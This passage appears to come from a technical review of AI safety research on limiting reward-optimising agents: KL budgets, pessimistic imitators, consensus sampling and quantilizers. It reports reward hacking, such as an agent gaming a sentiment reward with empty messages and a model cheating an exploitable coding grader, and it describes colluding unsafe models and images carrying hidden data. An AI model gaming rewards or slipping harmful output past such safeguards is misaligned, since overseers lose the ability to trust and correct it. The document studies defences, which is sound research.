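The proof uses only the time step. The event "it is now step T" first occurs at step T, and its complexity is about K(T). However large t is, some later number has a very short description. A 1970 theorem of Zvonkin and Levin shows that, as t grows, the complexity of the simplest number after t is eventually smaller than any computable function of t that tends to infinity.

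Powers of ten show how slowly the safe budget grows with more data. A program can pick out step 10ⁿ by specifying only n. If the record grows from a thousand steps to a billion, the next power of ten goes from 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, but its description grows by only a few bits. That millionfold increase in data would raise the safe budget by perhaps two nats.

However, waiting for the next power of ten can take up to nine times as long as the entire history so far, and Proposition 2 puts no limit on the wait. Step 10¹⁰⁰ is simple to describe but will never arrive. The practical argument therefore depends on ordinary novelty. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also ask the reader to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with the simplest one from the reader's second month of life. The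 recent event is harder to describe, but unprecedented events still happen.

They conclude that developers who want a reference for limiting an agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

### The teacher experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens with a real model, using Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. They used the base version, which had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral also served as the copy from which the agent could diverge only by a limited amount.

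After each student reply, a separate model, DistilBERT, scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. This reward plausibly correlates with good teaching when the teacher talks like a normal person, but nobody would want an agent to maximise it.

The agent had a KL budget for the whole conversation. One output of its network set the share of the remaining budget to spend on the next token, and the program then deducted the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for the chosen token to Mixtral's. Training lasted six million steps, with the budget rising from zero over the first three million. Three runs ended with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

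With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. Mixtral, as the student, then sent empty replies, which DistilBERT scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges can earn more total reward because they are short, so more of them fit in a conversation. If a normal exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes eight, a 256-token conversation has room for six normal exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The agent also changed from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

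Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came at the beginning, because the first few empty lines were unlikely under Mixtral and used up much of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 follows the same pattern, diverging once when it switches and very little afterwards.

A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies. The agent still used nearly all of it trying to get empty replies, with moderate success.

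The researchers then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens without raising the total budgets. The share of empty teacher lines stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average budget per token had halved. Once an agent has used the part of its budget needed to switch to a new pattern, a longer conversation only gives it more time in that pattern. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence instead of divergence per token.

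Finally, GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

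More optimisation made the teacher worse in every comparison, and simpler.

### Which steps the experiment tests

The argument behind Theorem 1 has four steps, and the experiment supports them unequally.

| Step | Evidence from the experiment |
|---|---|
| The copy gives some probability to behaviour the demonstrator would never show | Indirect |
| An agent can find that behaviour and amplify it | Strong |
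| Policies that nearly maximise reward are simple | None |
| The copy is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in new situations | Partial |

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether near-maximal policies are simple. Silence is simple and probably the best policy for this reward, but its simplicity doesn't come from being the best. In the theorem, the policy has a short description because "maximise this reward" is a short instruction. For the theorem's reasoning to apply here, Mixtral would have to assign some probability to reward-seeking itself, and the teacher's silence is not evidence that it does.

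The claim that silence is unlike the demonstrator depends on a judgement about how often real teachers stay silent. With 10 nats, an agent can turn an event with a probability of one in 22,026 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to statements such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

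That is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted. The calculation also assumes that the agent always falls silent, but the 10-nat agent had only moderate success. An agent needs only about 4 nats to make a one-in-22,000 event happen half the time. A language model also learns from all kinds of documents, presumably including blank forms and broken transcripts, so silence may be less rare in files that contain the word "Teacher" than it is among real teachers.

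The experiment gives only partial evidence about new situations, because no unprecedented event set off the change. The agent made the conversation strange by itself, and Mixtral continued the pattern. Language models tend to continue repetitive text, so Mixtral need not reason like an ideal Bayesian to produce this result. The experiment does clearly show that an agent can use a modest budget to push a good predictor into a pattern it would seldom enter by itself. The predictor then gives the pattern high probability, so continuing it uses little of the budget.

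### Does the theorem apply to neural networks?

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm. But they argue that it formally models very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that become more careful and open-minded.

Neural networks share its bias towards simplicity, at least in small problems. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that learn functions of true-or-false inputs, and found a bias towards simple functions strong enough to offset the exponentially larger number of complex ones. This makes the theorem more relevant, but is far from showing that a language model assigns probability to programs that imitate people until some event and then maximise reward.

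Ordinary training gives a network little reason to match the probability that the ideal predictor assigns to such behaviour. The modified programs in the proof have a combined weight that may be as low as 2^(−Δ), which is about a billionth when Δ = 30. If a network squared that weight, the behaviour would become a billion times less likely, but the network's expected loss relative to the ideal predictor would rise by only about 0.00000003 bits. Switching to the behaviour would then add 60 bits to the agent's divergence from the copy, instead of 30. A real copy may give such behaviour about the ideal probability, or far more or less, depending on how the network generalises.

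Recent theory supports this doubt. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines which guarantees of the ideal predictor still hold for learned models, which only approximate it because of limited capacity and imperfect training. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines the same question for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Even a perfect training score ensures that the model matches the ideal only on cases the training data covers. A small average error can concentrate in rare environments and rarely tried actions, and the worst-case error doubles with each additional bit in the environment's description. Suwandi's theorems are about predicting the environment's responses, not a person's actions, but the point about missing data applies equally to a copy trained on the same kind of loss.

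A real copy may therefore be overconfident in new situations, like the demonstrator models that Rudner and colleagues studied. With such a copy, the agent would incur a large penalty for switching to maximising reward. It would also incur one for doing what the person would really have done, if the copy had settled on something else. The theorem's particular failure might not occur, but the limit on the agent would still depend on the copy's guess about what the person would do.

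An ideal copy of the trusted policy can work out what a person would do in a new situation, just as an agent might work out what its reward means there, and it puts most of its weight on sensible predictions. But a KL limit also depends on the small weight the copy gives to other predictions, because an optimiser can move all its probability onto the actions they predict.

### Small models and odd rewards

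Mixtral is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the agent was weaker still, since its policy added only one trained layer to Mixtral's internal activations. Cohen and colleagues say that both were too weak to show the theorised failure directly. A better copy might predict more confidently that teachers keep talking, which would increase the penalty for silence, while a better agent might find something that earns more reward than silence. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

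The figures of 10 and 20 nats also don't carry over to other models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably under a KL constraint while using only a small budget, and concludes that effective budgets depend on the model.

The reward was also easy to exploit. Scoring an empty reply 0 instead of 0.5 would have prevented this exploit, but designers usually discover such loopholes afterwards, and closing one can open another. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model learning to answer questions about space sometimes left its reasoning section empty and still received the reward for correct format. The researchers added a reward for length, and the model then added more empty sections. They also found that even a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001 prevented training from collapsing. The study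 didn't test KL budgets, but it shows the same drift towards simple, empty output under a different reward.

### Normal sentences, abnormal plans

In the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, one participant suggests that a KL penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, keeping the model from writing gibberish but hardly restricting its long-term plans. The model may then write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. The participant who opened the discussion is more hopeful, because language models seem less prone to the bizarre strategies that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found, and training methods that make small changes to the policy might be part of the reason. But this participant also thinks designers want small changes in outcomes, which small changes in action probabilities do not guarantee.

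The teacher experiment fits the pessimistic view, although the sentences disappeared as well. One possible fix is to compare the agent with the copy at several scales, both token by token and through a summary of the whole conversation. A summary such as "The teacher said nothing for 20 turns" sounds odd even if each silent turn looks likely given the one before.

Checking the agent's summaries could help only if they were compared with a better reference than Mixtral, such as a separate model that predicts real conversations more accurately. A summary is a function of the transcript, so the KL divergence between two policies' summaries can't exceed the divergence between their full transcripts. If the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral over the whole conversation, its summaries are within 10 nats of Mixtral's too.

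### Later tests

Cohen and colleagues published their paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the teacher experiment or published a formal rebuttal of the theorem since, but work from 2026 is relevant to both.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a language model on coding tasks with an exploitable grader. Without a penalty, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under a system prompt that cast it as a programmer. A heavier KL penalty against the initial model suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the initial model's under every prompt. A different penalty, on output that the initial model's default persona would rarely produce, suppressed the cheating and kept the gains from training.

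A tight enough KL limit against a learned copy can stop a known exploit, but it may also prevent most of the improvement that training was meant to achieve. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires a tight budget. The other penalty's success suggests that the choice of reference matters as much as the weight, though a common coding exploit is much easier to detect than a rare, catastrophic action.

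Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the mathematics of unprecedented events to build a safeguard. Their agent is an ideal Bayesian planner whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose model of the world allows for a reward of −L. After a simple event happens for the first time, programs that predict −L from then on still have some weight in that model. If L is large enough, they lower the agent's expected reward below a threshold, and a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor therefore acts just when, under Theorem 1, a KL limit would leave the agent free to maximise reward.

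Covering more complex events requires doubling L for every extra bit in an event's description, which also makes the agent more cautious about harmless novelty. Like the copy in Theorem 1, this agent cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether the trade-off between safety and performance is workable.

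## Excluding whatever the trusted policy might never do, and asking for help

An ordinary learned copy of the trusted policy averages many models of it, so an optimiser can amplify an action that only a few of those models predict. One remedy is to stop the agent from taking an action on its own when plausible models disagree about whether the trusted policy would ever take it. The agent then asks for help more often. Cohen and colleagues, who proved how badly ordinary copies can fail, recommend this remedy and state its principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

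### The lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define an imitator that works this way. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. The list may be infinite, as long as someone could number its entries. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

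1. Rank the models by weight.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and α = 0.1, the imitator drops only the last model, which has 5% of the total weight.

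Suppose the demonstrator is a driver approaching a parked van, and the imitator has kept two models with equal weights:

| | Brake | Steer around | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.1 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If Model 1 is correct, the car never accelerates towards the van, because neither the imitator nor the driver would choose to, whereas an ordinary copy would accelerate 10% of the time. If Model 2 is correct, the car accelerates 4% of the time, always because the driver chose to, compared with 20% if the driver made every decision. Each request for help also helps to show which model is correct, since seeing the driver accelerate once would rule out Model 1.

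The imitator avoids the problem with ordinary copies because it takes the minimum of the probabilities that plausible models give an action, so no single model can raise the result as it could in an average. Programs that predict a sudden switch to maximising reward may still be on the list, but they can only lower the probabilities of other actions. As long as a correct model is also on the list, anything the person would never do gets zero probability.

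The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the paper, applies this to mesa-optimizers, learned programs that pursue their own goals. Such a program might predict the demonstrator correctly for years and then deviate. The post recommends asking for help when plausible models disagree, but notes that eliminating mesa-optimizers in practice may not be easy.

### A limit at least as strict as the real one

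The imitator can also replace the ordinary copy as the reference for an agent that maximises reward. Write ν for the imitator's probabilities before it asks for help, τ for the trusted policy's and π for the agent's. If the true model is among those kept, then

ν(a|s) ≤ τ(a|s) for every action a

because a minimum can't exceed any of the numbers it covers. Replacing τ with the smaller ν raises every ratio inside the KL formula, so

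KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

Any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted policy. An ordinary copy doesn't guarantee this. If Model 1 is correct, an agent that always accelerates has infinite divergence from both the driver and the imitator but is only 2.3 nats from the average. The limit is also stricter than necessary. For example, an agent that brakes half the time and otherwise steers around the van is 0.09 nats from the driver and 0.37 from the imitator.

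The same inequality applies to the other limits. If an agent takes no action more than ten times as often as ν prescribes, it also takes no action more than ten times as often as τ prescribes. Any action to which τ assigns zero probability also has zero probability under ν.

The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so an agent that must always act can't match them. In the driving example, it comes closest by braking 75% of the time and steering around the van 25%, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. About 90 such steps would use up a budget of 20 nats. If the models disagree completely, every action has zero probability and every policy has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally by handing the choice to a person. Designers can give interrupted runs a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever its limit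 allows.

### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and useless, so the guarantees need a bound on the number of requests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, with some prior weight w. They don't assume that the environment ever restarts, so the results cover a driver with only one car. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is among those kept at every step. The bound on requests is

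E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions. Since the sum of the cubes is finite, the imitator can't go on asking 1% of the time forever. It could ask with probability 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and infinitely many in total, at an ever lower rate.

The paper tests the imitator on an imaginary travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the employee. Clients quit when the evidence that someone is getting their tastes wrong reaches 100 to 1, so a client who always wants a star quits at the first restaurant without one.

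With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. In most steps, no client needs a recommendation, so these requests amount to about 4% of the real decisions. After 1,000 steps in one run, the models the imitator still kept gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

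The theorem allows far more requests than the experiment produced. For these settings, its bound on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so an agent could ask for help at every step for as long as it runs without exceeding the bound. Because α has to be well below w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so doubling the number of equally weighted models makes it 16 times as large. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a tighter bound exists.

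They suggest raising w by having the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts. This works quickly if most of the wrong models soon make bad predictions, but slowly if each wrong model differs from the true one at only a single step, since each observation then eliminates only one of them.

While the true model is among those kept, the imitator's total probability of an action, including the times it asks, is also at most ν + θτ, which is at most (1 + θ)τ. So at any step, no action is more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator, and this limit tightens as requests become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, over a whole run, events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, if the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. But over the travel agency's 32,768 steps, the bound is informative only for events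 with a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

### Pessimism about the world

The imitator doesn't try to outperform its demonstrator. An agent that does has to predict the results of its own actions, and those predictions may also be wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier designed an agent that takes the worst case over models of the world instead of models of the demonstrator. The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until their total exceeds a number β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case return:

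choose π to maximise min over kept models ν of V(π, ν)

Here ν is a world-model, and V(π, ν) is the expected return of following policy π if ν is correct, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent has two world-models and two plans:

| | Model with probability 0.9 | Model with probability 0.1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
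| Novel plan | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps both models and chooses the familiar plan. With β = 0.8, it keeps only the more likely model and chooses the novel plan, as it would if it used the average.

Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs. It calculates the return X that the mentor would get in that world, and compares it with its own best worst-case return, Y. It defers if

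X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where Z is a fresh random number above zero. If X is 0.7, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10% of the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring eventually goes to zero, and that the agent's expected return becomes at least as high as the mentor's. They don't prove how long this takes.

Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. For an event E that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

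1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is a positive number that depends on E. The mentor may still cause E. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the true world-model and make a second version in which all rewards are zero forever once E has happened. The list of models includes this version, because checking for E takes little extra computation.
2. Until E happens, both versions make the same predictions, so the second always has c times the weight of the first.
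3. The weight of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the second version for as long as E has not happened.
4. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case return of zero. The agent chooses a plan with a positive worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

The proof that ordinary copies fail used the same kind of program. In a worst-case calculation, however, such programs protect against E because the agent gains nothing by causing it.

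Nobody has to describe or even think of E. A single value of β also covers all events with a large enough c at once, because the guarantee can fail only if the true model's weight falls too far. But β has to be extremely high. If the second version is 20 bits longer than the first, c is about one in a million. With w = 0.1, a 99% guarantee then requires a β of about 0.999999999. At that setting, the agent also avoids being the first to cause any harmless event that is equally simple.

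The theorem leads to the support constraint when E is the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero, provided that a program within the limits can identify those actions. The agent learns this constraint without anyone giving it the mentor's probabilities.

However, the agent doesn't have to take each action about as often as the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Whatever β is, the agent comes to choose heads measurably more than half the time. An observer who suspects this bias will eventually be 99% sure of it, which would seldom happen if the mentor made every choice. With β near 1, the precedent theorem probably keeps the agent from making the choice that first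 makes the observer 99% sure, so the mentor probably makes that choice, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close to certainty.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar worst case to screen individual actions. They compare the possible theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, so the safe course is to listen to the most alarmed member, after allowing for how plausible each theory is. Their rule picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm:

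| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The rule selects theory 2 and estimates the risk at 50%, while the weighted average is about 6%. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the true risk never exceeds the estimate. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

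### Consensus sampling

All these methods require calculating over a huge list of hypotheses. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a related idea to a handful of existing models, such as language models from different developers. The algorithm only has to draw outputs from each model and compute the probability that each model gives to any output. The paper focuses on harms that inspection can't find, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image or a vulnerability planted in a long program.

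The designers have k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. They also choose a maximum number of rounds, R. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise, start a new round.
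5. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

An output to which only one model assigns high probability has a low ratio, so the algorithm seldom returns it. For the two driver models, with s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm brakes with probability 0.6, steers around the van with probability 0.2 and abstains with probability 0.2. Abstaining is similar to the pessimistic imitator's asking for help.

Now add a malicious third model that always accelerates, and set s = 2:

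| | Brake | Steer around | Accelerate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model at random | 43.3% | 16.7% | 40% | 0 |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Consensus, R = 3 | 52.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Consensus, R = 10 | 59.9% | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |

The car still accelerates because Model 2 sometimes does. A lower s makes the algorithm more cautious, but with s = 1 it would always abstain here, since every action has zero probability under at least one of the three models. An adversary who controls one model can therefore block every answer when s = 1.

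Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of unsafe outputs,

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

In one round, the algorithm returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. That can't exceed the average over the s safest models, and running R rounds multiplies the risk by at most R. The output therefore obeys a ratio cap of R relative to the average of the safe models, even though nobody knows which models those are. In the example, the two original models accelerate 10% of the time on average, so the bound is 10% for R = 1 and 30% for R = 3.

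The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum over all outputs of the average of the s lowest probabilities. If more than half the models are safe, Z is at least Δ/s, where Δ measures how much the safe models overlap:

Δ = Σ over outputs y of the lowest probability that any safe model gives y

With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 0.9ᴿ of the time, where R is the number of rounds. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes 44 rounds, which allows up to 44 times the safe models' average risk. In the worst case, no other method can improve either the abstention rate or the risk guarantee without worsening the other.

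Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, an image generator. Two sources used the model normally, and a third hid a fictitious credit-card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would have produced a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

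The paper acknowledges that this was an easy case. The malicious source gave a probability of one to its own image and zero to everything else, and the two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The formula then predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fit the results, allowing for the small sample of 30 prompts.

Separately developed language models may hardly overlap in long texts. Two models that differ only in how they punctuate could give the same essay very different probabilities. Overlap is more likely for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as a chemical formula. Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap by using a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide anything. Large models would give it hints and then check its answers.

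### Adversarial models and the removal of abstention

An adversary who controls some of the models can also give very low probabilities to good outputs, which makes the algorithm less likely to accept them. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that tolerates this and never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but records every rejected output and its acceptance probability. If all the rounds fail, it takes up to s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave, and it returns the output with the largest sum.

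The risk then has a second term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true for a fixed Z above zero, but when the models barely overlap, the required R may be enormous.

The experiments used simulated groups of models, with probabilities based on the outputs of three Qwen language models on harmful prompts. The paper reports a "safe rate", the share of all attempts in which the final response came from a safe model. Subtracting this and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share that came from an unsafe model:

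| Setting | Algorithm | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | New | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0 |
| Half unsafe | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | New | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0 |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | New | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0 |

The new algorithm is much safer by the paper's measure, but that measure counts every abstention as a failure. If abstaining does no harm, the original looks safer, because it returned fewer responses from unsafe models in all three settings. The new algorithm is far more useful when it does answer, especially under collusion, where only about one in twelve of the original's answers came from a safe model. Neither column measures the risk that the theorem bounds, because a response from an unsafe model may be harmless.

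The original algorithm's high abstention rate also shows that the second term in the bound was not negligible here. Both algorithms run the same rounds, so the new one must have used its last step in most cases.

The paper adds a feedback rule for responses that later prove unsafe. For each one, the program finds the model that gave the response the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe.

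### When the list misses a possibility

Nobody can run the pessimistic imitator or the pessimistic agent on a realistic problem. Restricting the imitator to models that run in linear time makes it computable in principle, but it would still have to weigh an astronomical number of programs. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent by working through every possible future up to a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, it looks 44 steps ahead. If each step has only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, that makes 8⁴⁴ futures, or about 5 × 10³⁹.

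The obvious approximation is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same record and use the lowest probability that any of them gives each action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where catastrophe is possible. Using it there would require a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. If none of ten networks represents the possibility that a driver might never accelerate towards a parked van, the minimum won't reflect it either, and the networks' agreement will make the mistake look like knowledge. Networks with the same design and training data are especially likely to miss the same possibilities.

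Networks with a softmax output also never give an action exactly zero probability, so the minimum across them is never zero either. Suppose that, in the four-action table, three networks give D probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, and give the correct probabilities for the other actions. Under a KL penalty with w = 5, an agent that uses the lowest of these still takes D about 27% of the time, with an expected harm of about 270,000. Under the true policy, the expected harm would be 6. Designers would need either at least one network that gives D a far lower probability or a threshold below which they treat a probability as zero.

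Consensus sampling avoids the computational problem but depends on the models failing independently. An adversary who plants a hidden trigger has to plant the same one in more than k − s models to defeat the guarantee. But a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, often works on many models at once, and then fewer than s are safe for that prompt.

The Bayesian methods require a correct model of the demonstrator to be on the list of candidates. A longer list is more likely to include one, but it also spreads the prior weight more thinly, so designers need a smaller α and the bound on requests for help rises steeply. Designers also have to guess the true model's prior weight to set α at all, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general guidance on how to do that.

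If no model on the list is correct, more data favours whichever models predict the observations best. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result can be adapted to this case by replacing the correct model with the closest ones. But a model can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think their imitator would plausibly still be safe if the best available approximation of the demonstrator seldom caused the bad event, but they haven't proved it.

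## How permitted steps can add up to an unsafe course

Many kinds of harm require a series of actions, but most of the limits described so far apply to one action at a time. An agent can obey such a limit at every step and still follow a course that the trusted policy would almost never take.

Suppose a trusted policy chooses evenly between left and right for 20 steps. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, all equally likely, so it follows any particular one about once in a million runs. An agent picks the sequence with the highest proxy reward and follows it every time:

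| | Each step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Within the trusted policy's support? | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's probability divided by the trusted policy's | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| KL divergence | 0.69 nats | 13.9 nats |

A ratio cap of 2 at each step rules out nothing here. If the only harmful sequence is the one the agent favours, the agent's expected harm is a million times the trusted policy's. The KL divergence is more informative, but only if designers look at the total across all steps. This is also why longer conversations didn't restrain the agents in the teacher experiment.

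Designers could keep every 20-step sequence at most ten times as likely as under the trusted policy by tightening the cap at each step to 10^(1/20), or about 1.12. The agent could then raise the probability of a 50% action only to 56%. With 1,000 steps, the same tenfold limit would let it reach only 50.1%. A single cap on the whole run is more useful because the agent can choose which steps to change. If the run has 20 choices, each 50-50 under the trusted policy, a whole-run cap of 10 lets the agent decide any three with certainty, which makes a sequence eight times as likely, and leave the rest at 50-50.

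### Support given the state and support given the history

The support constraint can exclude every sequence the trusted policy never follows, but only if it depends on what came before. For example, a clerk might change a supplier's bank details on 10% of days, approve payments on 60% and do neither on the rest. The clerk never does one on the day after the other, so that suppliers have time to confirm any change.

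Suppose the agent's state is the screen it sees each morning, which always looks the same. Given that state, both actions are in the clerk's support. An agent that copies the two percentages without optimising anything changes a payee one day and approves payments the next about 6% of the time. Its ratios are all 1 and its KL divergence is zero when measured state by state, but its divergence over two days is infinite. If a faulty reward favoured fast payment to new accounts, an optimiser could use this combination at every opportunity.

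A constraint that uses the whole history prevents this, since the clerk's probability of approving payments on the day after a change is zero. In general, if each action has a nonzero probability given everything before it, the whole sequence does too, because a product of nonzero numbers is never zero. The trusted policy might therefore follow the same sequence, though perhaps only once in a million runs.

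Designers could also add yesterday's action to the state. If the state includes everything that determines what happens next, a constraint based on the state is enough to keep the agent out of any situation the trusted policy never reaches. To enter such a situation, the agent would have to step from one the trusted policy does reach, and that step would be outside the trusted policy's support.

It is hard to know whether the state is complete. A full history includes everything the agent has observed, but histories seldom repeat. Twenty two-way choices produce over a million possible histories, so a record of 10,000 runs covers at most 1% of them. A learned copy of the trusted policy has to generalise to the rest.

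### Quantilizing at every step

A quantilizer's expected harm from a single choice is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. If it quantilizes separately at each of n steps, a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the bound on expected harm rises to (1/q)ⁿ times the trusted policy's.

MIRI's announcement of quantilizers mentions an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash. Suppose the trusted policy is a trader who sells heavily on a random 10% of days, and that heavy selling has the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then sells heavily every day. If ten days of heavy selling in a row cause a crash, the chance of a crash in a given ten-day period rises from one in ten billion to a certainty. But the brokerage fees for heavy selling rise only tenfold, however long the agent runs,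 because each day's fees add to the total.

Jessica Taylor's treatment of repeated choices assumes a series of independent games in which both rewards and costs add up. Each game's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's total.

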